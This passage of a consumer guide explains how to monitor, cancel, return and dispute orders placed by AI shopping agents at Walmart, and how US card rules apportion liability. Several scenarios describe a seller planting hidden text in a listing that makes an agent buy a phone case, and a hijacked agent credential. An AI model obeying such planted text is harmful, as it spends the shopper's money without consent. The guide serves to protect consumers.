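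Walmart doesn't see the conversation in which the customer asked for the kettle, so the list can't include the request. It probably also leaves out the rejected products and the reason for the choice. The last column of the table is inference.

| Missing detail | Who might need it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer asked for | The customer, Walmart's customer service, or a bank handling a dispute | The conversation in the agent's app |
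| What the agent then asked Walmart for | Walmart and the agent's maker, to find out whose software made the mistake | Both companies' logs, which customers may not be able to see |
| Which other kettles the agent could have bought | The customer | Walmart's logs, and perhaps the agent's app |
| Why the agent chose this one | The customer and the agent's maker | Perhaps nowhere |

The conversation is the easiest of these to get, but customers are also most likely to lose it, because people delete old chats. A customer with a bad order should save a copy of the request and the agent's reply before deleting any chats.

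It's harder to find out why the agent chose an item. If the customer asks a week later why it bought the $48 kettle, the AI model may produce a plausible explanation without any record of how it chose. It's better to have the agent write a short note with each order, naming the cheapest suitable alternative and saying why it didn't buy that one. The note may not give the real reason either, but the customer can at least check whether the alternative exists.

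The profile also identifies the agent, not the person who instructed it. If a couple share one Muse account, the list won't show which of them asked for the kettle.

### A weekly review

How often a customer should check depends mainly on how long they have to undo an order. They may have very little time to cancel, so leaving on any new-order notifications from Walmart or the agent is useful. For returns, a weekly check is usually enough, and it also limits how long a faulty agent can keep spending. Someone who has just given an agent a spending cap might check daily for the first two weeks.

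A review could go like this:

1. Match each order in the agent's list to a request. An order that nobody asked for is more worrying than a badly chosen one.
2. Compare the item, seller, quantity, total and address with the request in the agent's app, using the customer's own words and not the agent's summary of them.
3. Pick one product the agent chose freely and look for a cheaper equivalent on Walmart's website.
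4. Look through the household's own orders for duplicates. Purchases that nobody remembers may come from an agent that still has the password.
5. Check the account for subscriptions and repeat orders that nobody in the household set up.
6. Add up what the agent spent. The total may also show whether the cap applies to each order.

One wrong size is no reason to give up on an agent, but some signs call for a quick response.

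| Sign | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The agent misread one request | Reword the request and watch the next few orders |
| It often spends just under the cap | Lower the cap and ask for cheaper alternatives |
| It placed the same order twice, or split one basket into several orders | Go back to approving every order |
| Its maker has just released a new model | Approve the next few orders, even if the old model did well |
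| It placed an order nobody asked for, bought gift cards or used a strange address | Revoke its access first and investigate afterwards |

Frequent spending just under the cap may be harmless if the customer chose the cap to fit a regular purchase, such as a $28 cap for an agent that buys a $27 bag of dog food every three weeks.

### Cancelling before the order ships

Before cancelling a bad order, the customer should turn order approval back on, because an agent told to keep the house stocked with dog food may place the order again after it is cancelled.

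They should also cancel in Walmart's own app or website, because the four actions 虎嗅网 listed for approved agents don't include cancelling and the agent may be unable to do it. fone.tips' *How to cancel a Walmart order* advises using "Request Cancellation" in the purchase history within 30 minutes for an order that Walmart will ship, or at least three hours before a pickup slot. fone.tips is a small how-to site, so the deadline shown on the order is a better guide.

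Walmart's Canadian help page, *Edit or cancel an order*, describes a similar system. Customers there can cancel most orders before they ship. They can also remove items or reduce quantities, which would help if an agent ordered too much, but the time they have to do this depends on the pickup or delivery slot. Customers can't edit Express orders, though they can cancel them before shipment. The American rules may differ in detail.

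Sellers on Walmart's marketplace can cancel an order only before it ships, according to *Orders & returns*, Walmart's guide for sellers. Some sellers stop accepting cancellations sooner. Avery, which makes labels and other office supplies, starts processing Walmart orders immediately and can't cancel them after that, according to its *Walmart Marketplace Cancellation Request*. A customer whose agent orders the wrong labels from Avery has to wait for them to arrive and then send them back.

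For marketplace orders, the customer is charged when the seller marks the goods as shipped, according to Walmart's *Shipping, cancellations, and refunds*. A customer who cancels before then may see a pending payment disappear rather than have to wait for a refund.

### Returning the goods

Walmart says customers can use its returns process if an agent does not act as intended, EconoTimes reported in October. This probably means customers can return an agent's order on the same terms as any other. It's unclear whether Walmart would make an exception for an agent's mistake, for example by accepting goods it normally refuses or allowing more time.

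The ordinary periods are generous for most goods. The table follows Walmart's *Free Returns*.

| Goods | Time to return |
|---|---|
| Most items | 90 days |
| Goods from most marketplace sellers, consumer electronics, computer components, vacuum cleaners and electric bikes | 30 days |
| Hearing aids, prescription glasses and contact lenses | 60 days |
| Most wireless phones, and luxury or collectible goods from marketplace sellers | 14 days |
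| Major appliances | 2 days |
| Perennials, shrubs and trees | 365 days |
| Pharmaceuticals, diabetes monitoring systems, weapons, ammunition and some other goods | No returns |

A customer who checks orders weekly could miss the deadline for returning a washing machine, but even a $200 cap would normally stop an agent from buying one without approval. Medicines are a bigger problem because a $15 box fits under almost any cap and may be impossible to return. Customers should buy medicines themselves or approve every order that includes them.

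To return something, the customer finds the order in their purchase history and selects "Start a return." They can take many items to a Walmart store without repacking them or printing a label. A refund to a credit card can take ten business days, while a refund to a Walmart gift card takes about three hours.

The rules differ slightly for goods sold by other businesses. Under Walmart's *Seller-fulfilled returns policy*, updated in May 2026, marketplace sellers must normally accept returns for at least 30 days, starting seven days after the item ships. The customer only has to request the return in that time and can send the item back later. Walmart issues the refund when the carrier first scans the parcel or, if the customer takes the item to a Walmart shop, when the shop receives it.

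Sellers can't charge for return postage or offer a discount to talk the customer out of a return. Walmart does let them set rules in advance that allow customers to keep certain goods and still get a full or partial refund. A seller may also offer a replacement, but the customer can decline it. That matters if the agent ordered the wrong model, because the replacement would be the same model.

Customers may have to contact the seller directly to return bulky goods, luxury goods and items that arrive in several boxes, rather than taking them to a Walmart shop. The seller may charge up to 20% of the price if such an item comes back in poor condition, so it's sensible to check what the agent ordered before opening the box.

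A customer who discovers the mistake after the return deadline can still ask for a refund. Walmart allows its customer service staff to make late refunds on marketplace purchases in "extenuating circumstances." An order placed by a faulty agent might qualify, and a saved copy of the conversation would help show what went wrong.

Returns work less well for cheap goods. Few people will drive to a shop to get back $7 for the wrong washing-up liquid, even though the return is free. So an agent that makes many small mistakes could cost a family a fair amount without the family returning anything. The customer should count these mistakes in the weekly review, including those they don't bother to correct.

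### Revoking access and deleting the profile

Order approval may be enough for an agent that is only careless, and it still lets the agent search and fill a basket. If the customer no longer trusts the agent at all, Walmart promises that they can go further and revoke its access or delete its profile. Rijo quotes Walmart as saying that customers can turn off an agent's permissions "at any time."

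Walmart already offers similar controls to the businesses that sell on its marketplace. *Delegated access authorization* describes how a seller can give each outside service provider its own access, choose what that provider can do and revoke its access. A seller can therefore dismiss the company that manages its orders without locking out the one that writes its product listings. Shopping agents' separate credentials should work the same way.

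It's unclear what happens to the order list when a customer deletes a profile. Walmart might keep the list, move the orders into the customer's own history or remove the label showing which agent placed them. It is therefore safer to revoke access first, save the list, and delete the profile only after any refunds arrive.

Neither measure undoes what the agent has already done. Most of this table is inference.

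| | After the customer revokes access |
|---|---|
| New orders through the Gateway | Should stop |
| Orders already placed | Probably still arrive unless the customer cancels them |
| Subscriptions and repeat deliveries | May continue |
| Instructions saved in the agent's app | Remain until the customer deletes them |
| Conversations and purchase details held by the agent's maker | Remain, subject to the maker's privacy policy |

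Repeat deliveries are easy to overlook. Walmart's Daniel Danker told Digital Commerce 360 that customers have always been able to put certain items on "subscription or repeat order," and that automated shopping by agents is a more sophisticated version. It isn't known whether Walmart lets agents start subscriptions. If it does, a subscription might continue after the agent is switched off, because ordinary subscriptions belong to the customer's account. Customers can check their account for subscriptions and cancel any they don't want.

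Instructions saved in the agent's app can remain after a customer revokes its access to Walmart. Suppose a customer has told Muse to reorder dog food every three weeks, then revokes its access. Muse may keep trying to order from Walmart, or look for the dog food at another shop where it can still buy. If the customer links Muse to Walmart again a few months later, the old instruction might start working again. The customer should delete the instruction in Muse's app when they revoke access.

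Revoking access also doesn't delete what Meta has learned from earlier orders. To remove that, the customer has to use whatever deletion settings Meta provides.

The agent may not lose access immediately after the customer revokes it, because in some systems a credential keeps working until it expires, often within an hour. The customer can check by asking the agent to put a cheap item in the basket. If the item appears in the Walmart account, the agent still has access, either through the Gateway or through a saved password.

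### From a wrong kettle to a refund

On Monday 7 December 2026, a customer asks an agent with a $50 cap to buy a kettle for a gas stove. The agent overlooks the last part, and at 9:10 p.m. it orders an electric kettle for $32 from a marketplace seller. The customer misses the confirmation email. The rest of this imaginary case follows the rules above:

- **Tuesday 8 December:** The seller marks the kettle as shipped, which triggers the $32 charge. It's now too late to cancel.
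- **Friday 11 December:** The parcel arrives, and the customer puts it in a cupboard without opening it.
- **Sunday 13 December:** During the weekly review, the customer sees the word "electric" in the agent's order list. The conversation in the agent's app still contains the words "gas stove", so the agent misread the request. The customer turns order approval back on, saves the conversation and starts a return.
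- **Wednesday 16 December:** The customer takes the kettle to a Walmart shop, which accepts it and issues the refund.
- **Thursday 31 December:** This is the tenth business day, not counting Christmas Day. The $32 should be back on the customer's credit card by now.

If the customer had read the email on Monday evening, they might have cancelled the order before the seller shipped it. If they had never checked the list and had found the kettle in February, they would probably have been too late for a refund, because the seller's minimum return period ended around 14 January. If Walmart had sold the kettle itself, the customer would have had until early March to return it.

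## Who pays when an agent's order is disputed

Returning the goods settles most bad orders, but sometimes the customer can't return them or never received them. A marketplace seller's return period may have ended, the order may be a medicine that Walmart doesn't take back, or a thief may have sent the goods to another address. The customer can then dispute the charge with the bank that issued the card stored at Walmart.

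*Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections against an agent's mistakes "murky." Federal rules on card payments and state laws on automated contracts apply to a Walmart order, but lawmakers wrote them with human shoppers in mind. Who pays also depends on whether the stored card is credit or debit.

### Credit cards

Regulation Z is the main federal rule on consumer credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, which is part of that rule, a purchase is unauthorised if the person who used the card had no authority to do so and the cardholder got no benefit from it. The cardholder then owes at most $50. If a stranger orders online using only the details printed on the card, the cardholder owes nothing.

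Authority can be actual, implied or apparent. Actual authority is the permission the customer gave. Implied authority covers whatever naturally goes with that permission, such as paying sales tax. Apparent authority exists when the customer's own behaviour leads others to believe that someone has permission. State law determines whether any of these exists in a particular case.

The official commentary covers cases where a cardholder gives a card to a relative or co-worker, who then uses it for more than the cardholder allowed. If a father lends his son a card for $40 of petrol and the son also buys $50 trainers, the father owes $90. He stays liable for his son's spending until he tells the bank that his son may no longer use the card. If the same rule applies to a shopping agent, the customer pays for the agent's mistakes.

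A customer can also report a billing error. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* covers charges for goods the customer refused or the shop didn't deliver as agreed, for example because it sent the wrong item or quantity, or delivered to the wrong place. It excludes complaints about the quality of goods the customer has accepted. The customer doesn't have to contact the shop first, but the bank must receive written notice within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the charge. The bank then has two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, to settle the dispute. Meanwhile, the customer can withhold the disputed amount, and the bank can't report it as overdue.

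A card dispute can give the customer more time than the return policy. If a marketplace seller shipped a toaster instead of a kettle on 8 December, the seller's minimum return period would end around 14 January. If the card statement went out on 20 December, the customer could dispute the charge until 18 February.

The words "as agreed" make it harder for customers to dispute an agent's mistake. If a customer asks for a king-size duvet but the agent orders a double and Walmart delivers a double, there is probably no billing error, because Walmart delivered what the agent agreed to buy.

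Regulation Z also lets customers raise most of their claims against a shop with the card issuer, and withhold what they still owe for the item. They must first try to settle the dispute with the shop. The purchase must be over $50 and made in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law decides where an online purchase takes place, so online customers can't always be sure of meeting that condition. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants* treats the issuer's duty on these claims as separate from its duty on billing errors, so a customer who fails on one may still succeed on the other.

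### Debit cards

Regulation E covers debit cards and most prepaid cards, though not those sold as gift cards. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit. Apparent authority isn't enough to make a transfer authorised, which helps the customer.

But the rule doesn't protect customers from someone they gave the "access device," meaning a card, code or other means of reaching the account. If that person exceeds their authority, the customer is "fully liable" until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. This exception doesn't apply if the person got the access device through fraud or robbery.

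When a transfer is unauthorised, the customer's share depends on how quickly they report it. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* gives these limits:

- $50 if the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card is lost or stolen.
- $500 if they take longer.
- No limit on transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first bad one, if the customer still hasn't reported it and the bank can show that a report would have prevented them.

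Suppose a thief spends $80 every day, starting on the Monday the customer discovers the theft. A customer who calls the bank by midnight on Wednesday owes at most $50. If they wait until the following Monday morning, they could owe $50 for the first three orders and $320 for the other four, for a total of $370 of the $560 stolen.

Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, even someone who writes a PIN on the card keeps the same protection, and banks can't use their own terms to impose greater liability for an unauthorised transfer.

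Debit cards protect buyers much less when the dispute is about the goods. NAFCU's *Disputed Territory* (2020), from the credit union trade group, notes that only Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, lets people recover money for goods that never arrived. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, has its own list of errors, and receiving the wrong item isn't on it. Wolters Kluwer's *Billing Error Procedures* explains that a complaint about anything not on the list doesn't start the official process.

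Debit customers therefore often depend on the card networks' own rules. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, says in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that the major networks go beyond federal law by not holding customers liable for unauthorised payments and by offering extra rights to a chargeback, in which the bank takes the money back from the shop. The association warns that agents may start to pay through cheaper systems, such as stablecoins, that lack these protections.

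### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act largely prevents a customer from arguing that no contract exists because no person saw the order. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted the act. Under section 14, in the version on the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* page, two computer systems can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. The act's official comments, from 1999, say that when a computer orders goods because stocks are low, the order is treated as its owner's, and an agent that reorders dog food works in much the same way.

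The West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error* lets a person cancel the effect of a mistake they made when dealing with another party's software, if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used them.

This right rarely helps when an agent places the order. If the customer confirms each order, the approval request is probably the required chance to correct a mistake. If the agent buys under a spending cap, the mistake is the agent's, and the comments limit the right to mistakes by people.

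The ordinary law of mistake covers most other errors. It can release a buyer if the seller had reason to know of the mistake. Walmart has no reason to question an order for one double duvet, but it might have to question an order for nine identical ones.

Section 10 also applies when two parties have agreed on a security procedure for catching errors. If only one party follows it, that party can avoid the effect of any error the other would have caught by following it. A spending cap might count as such a procedure.

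### What regulators and Visa said in 2026

In January, the Consumer Bankers Association wrote that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by agents. In November, Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes, still found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents. Bank Policy Institute's *AI Agents Raise New Questions Around Liability* (2026) quotes Representative Bill Foster, who worried in June about a lack of "legal certainty" when an agent makes an unauthorised payment.

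On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks are unfairly trying to make customers liable for agents. The examination may not lead to a rule.

Visa said in June that it would use essentially the same rules for agents' purchases as for others. Ortutay and Sweet report that it will ask whether the customer intended to buy and whether the shop processed the order correctly. Visa's Jack Forestell said the rules could change for cases where the customer and the shop both did their part but "something happened in the middle." The wrong duvet is such a case. Visa is collecting more data on agents' purchases to prevent these problems, but Forestell didn't say who would pay for them.

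| Settled | Still open for AI agents |
|---|---|
| A customer owes little or nothing when a stranger uses their card | Whether a stranger who plants text in a product listing has "used" the card |
| A customer pays when someone they gave a card to spends too much | Whether linking an agent that never sees the card counts as giving it the card |
| Two computer systems can make a binding contract | Whether an order above an agreed cap binds the customer |
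| A bank's terms can't raise the limits for unauthorised debit transfers | When a purchase by an agent is unauthorised in the first place |

Courts may have to answer these questions. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits.

### Is the agent a person?

Both regulations refer to a "person" who uses the card or starts the transfer. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could treat Muse as the customer's tool and the payment as the customer's own. It could also say that Meta, an organisation, acted through Muse with the customer's permission. The customer would probably lose an ordinary dispute either way.

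Walmart hides the card number from the agent, which gives debit customers another argument for not paying. They could say that they never gave the agent an access device, so the exception doesn't apply, and that the agent had no actual authority to buy the wrong thing. *New Reg E Liability*, a bank lawyer's article (Lande, 2026), instead assumes that people will give an agent their debit card number.

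The bank could reply that a profile that can charge a debit card is itself an "other means" of reaching the account. It could also reply that the customer gave the card to Walmart, which made the charge. Either reply could succeed, so customers can't rely on this argument.

### Four orders under a $100 cap

Suppose a customer has set a $100 cap and can't get a refund from Walmart. The table shows who would have the better argument if the customer disputed each order with the bank.

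| Order | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| An $80 double duvet instead of a king-size one | The bank | The bank |
| An $80 phone case that planted text made the agent buy | The customer, with good evidence | Probably the bank |
| A $150 order that Walmart let through | The customer, if they meet the conditions for raising a claim against Walmart | Probably the bank, though the customer has a good claim against Walmart |
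| $80 headphones that a hijacker sent to another address | The customer | The customer |

The customer allowed the agent to buy a duvet, but it bought the wrong one. This looks like the case of the son with the credit card, and returning the duvet doesn't change who had authority. The customer also has no claim against Walmart, which sent what the agent ordered. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity company Nametag, calls this a new refund trap, according to 虎嗅网. The customer's best hope is a late refund as a goodwill gesture.

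If a dishonest seller plants hidden text that makes an agent order a phone case, the purchase is arguably unauthorised under Regulation Z. Its commentary treats a purchase as unauthorised if someone got the card, or "otherwise initiated the transaction", through fraud. The matching comment in Regulation E covers only a person who got the access device through fraud, so it doesn't cover the seller, who never had the device.

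A debit customer could still argue that the seller started the transfer without authority. The bank would reply that the agent placed the order, and that the customer had allowed orders of that kind. With either card, the customer has to show that planted text caused the purchase. The seller may have deleted the text by then, and the only evidence may be in logs kept by Walmart or the agent's maker.

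The customer told Walmart that the agent couldn't spend more than $100 on its own, so Walmart can't easily claim that the customer led it to believe a $150 order was authorized. Walmart may also have failed to follow an agreed procedure for catching errors, which could release the customer from the contract under section 10. Walmart might answer that no transmission error occurred, because the agent sent exactly the order it had selected.

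The bank didn't know about the cap. A credit customer can still raise the claim against Walmart with the bank if they have asked Walmart first and meet the distance rule, because $150 is over the $50 minimum. A debit customer doesn't have this right, and the bank can argue that they are liable because they gave Walmart the card and Walmart exceeded its authority. The customer could call the charge an "incorrect" transfer, one of the errors listed in Regulation E, but it isn't clear that this covers a correctly calculated charge for an order nobody approved.

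Walmart may offer to refund only the $50 above the cap. The customer can reasonably ask for the full $150, because Walmart should have stopped the whole order, but they would have to return the goods. A customer who keeps and uses the goods will probably have to pay for them.

In the hijacked profile case, the customer gave the hijacker no permission and got no headphones. With a credit card, they owe at most $50, and probably nothing, because a stranger placed the order online. With a debit card, the reporting deadlines apply if the bank treats the stored card as a stolen access device. If the bank treats the order as a transfer made without an access device, the customer owes nothing as long as they report it within 60 days of the statement. It's safest to call the bank within two business days.

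The bank could argue that by creating the profile, the customer gave apparent authority to whoever used it. That argument can't succeed under Regulation E, which requires actual authority. It might succeed under Regulation Z in some states, though a stolen credential is weak evidence of permission.

### What the cap and the order list prove

The $100 cap shows how much the agent could spend without asking, not what the customer wanted it to buy. A bank will probably still present it as proof that the customer authorised any order up to that amount. The customer who got the wrong duvet has to pay either way, because the rules hold people liable even when someone they trusted with a card exceeds their instructions.

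The cap helps the customer most with the $150 order, where it is the main evidence against Walmart. Order approval can also be evidence. If order approval was on and Walmart has no record of the customer approving the order, even a $12 order is hard for Walmart to defend. A customer who did approve an order would struggle to claim that the agent had no permission.

Walmart keeps these records, so a customer should save a dated screenshot of the settings after choosing them. Without one, the customer may struggle to show that the cap was $100, not $200, on the day of the order.

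The order list is less useful after a hijack because an order placed with a copied credential would appear under Muse's name, just like one Muse placed. The customer would need other evidence, such as a strange delivery address or a Muse history with no request for headphones.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists at a conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed how a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Regulation Z suggests that banks compare a disputed purchase with the customer's usual spending, shops and home address. An $80 phone case from Walmart delivered to the customer's home would look normal on all three, even if planted text caused the order. The customer should therefore send the bank the conversation, the settings and the order record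 with the first complaint.

Customers who stop using an agent should also tell their bank, because deleting the profile notifies only Walmart. Under both regulations, a customer who has let another person spend stays liable for that person's spending until the bank is told that the permission has ended.

### What the terms say

Walmart's general terms disclaim losses from unauthorised use of an account, which could weaken a customer's claim against Walmart after a hijack. The terms don't reduce what the bank owes under federal law, so the customer should also claim from the bank.

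The agent's maker must follow the rule against going beyond what the shopper intends, but the only penalty Rijo describes is a block. Reports of Walmart's terms for agents mention no duty to repay the customer, and a customer would probably struggle to enforce an agreement between Walmart and Meta anyway.

Wells Fargo updated its online terms to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Inteligencia (2026) says in *AI Agent Liability*, a business blog post, that Citi, PNC and Citizens take the same position.

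For debit cards, such clauses should change less than they seem to, because Regulation E overrides them if a transfer is unauthorised, and customers were already liable for transfers they authorised. The clauses could still do harm by discouraging people from making good claims.

### Who should bear the loss

Banks argue that the customer chose the agent and gave it permission, and that the bank had no part in either decision. Lande warns that banks may end up "underwriting the risk" of agents' errors. This argument is fair for the duvet but weaker for planted text and hijacking, because protecting customers from fraud is one of the main reasons these rules exist. In September, a group of global banks also warned that shopping agents could outpace consumer protections (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

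Retailers can say that they shipped what the agent ordered and never saw the customer's request. Cross reports that retailers currently bear the loss from disputed agent purchases by default, under card rules written for human buyers. This is consistent with the banks' position, because federal rules decide whether the customer or the bank pays, and if the customer wins, the card network's rules may let the bank pass the loss to the retailer. Walmart has a strong case when an agent misreads a request, but a weak one when Walmart's own cap fails or when the agent was misled by text planted in a listing that Walmart sent it.

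Agent makers have said little about who should pay. They could argue that the customer wrote the request and chose the cap. Meta could add that Muse asks for approval before every purchase. But only the maker can correct a fault that affects thousands of customers, and it has less reason to do so quickly if it never pays for bad orders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that AI developers should get no exemption from liability for what their systems do, according to Cross. A Senate bill introduced in October would make developers liable when their agents cause hacking damage, but it wouldn't help a customer who received the wrong item.

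Cross also mentions a case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's defence that its chatbot had acted independently. People often cite the case to show that a company must answer for its AI. But Air Canada used the chatbot to serve its own customers, whereas with Muse it is the shopper who uses the agent. A bank could therefore cite the same case to argue that whoever puts an agent to work must answer for it, which here would mean the shopper.

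Consumer advocates want to keep the existing protections. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) told members of Congress in August that consumer law applies whether or not a company uses AI. It opposed special exemptions, which it said would shift the cost of misconduct onto its victims, and asked Congress to monitor how the law works for agents. But here the customer is the one using the AI, so agreeing that the law applies doesn't settle whether they authorised the duvet. Rust (2026) notes in the Consumer Federation of America's *Statement for the Record* that the law behind Regulation E is almost fifty years old. He was writing about fraud in general, but the law's assumption that a person makes every payment also reflects its age.

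Judging by the four orders, it seems fairer for the party that could most easily have prevented a loss to pay for it. Walmart would pay for the $150 order. The agent's maker would pay for an $80 duvet if the agent bought it despite a clear request, and the customer would pay if the request was vague. Existing rules come close to this for Walmart, but they give the customer no simple way to recover money from the agent's maker, and few people would sue Meta over $80.

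The Consumer Bankers Association suggests that the industry write private rules covering everyone involved, including agent developers. Such rules could let a bank recover the cost of the duvet from the agent's developer, much as it can now from a shop. Developers would have to agree to join, and they might do so only if card networks or large retailers such as Walmart required it for access.
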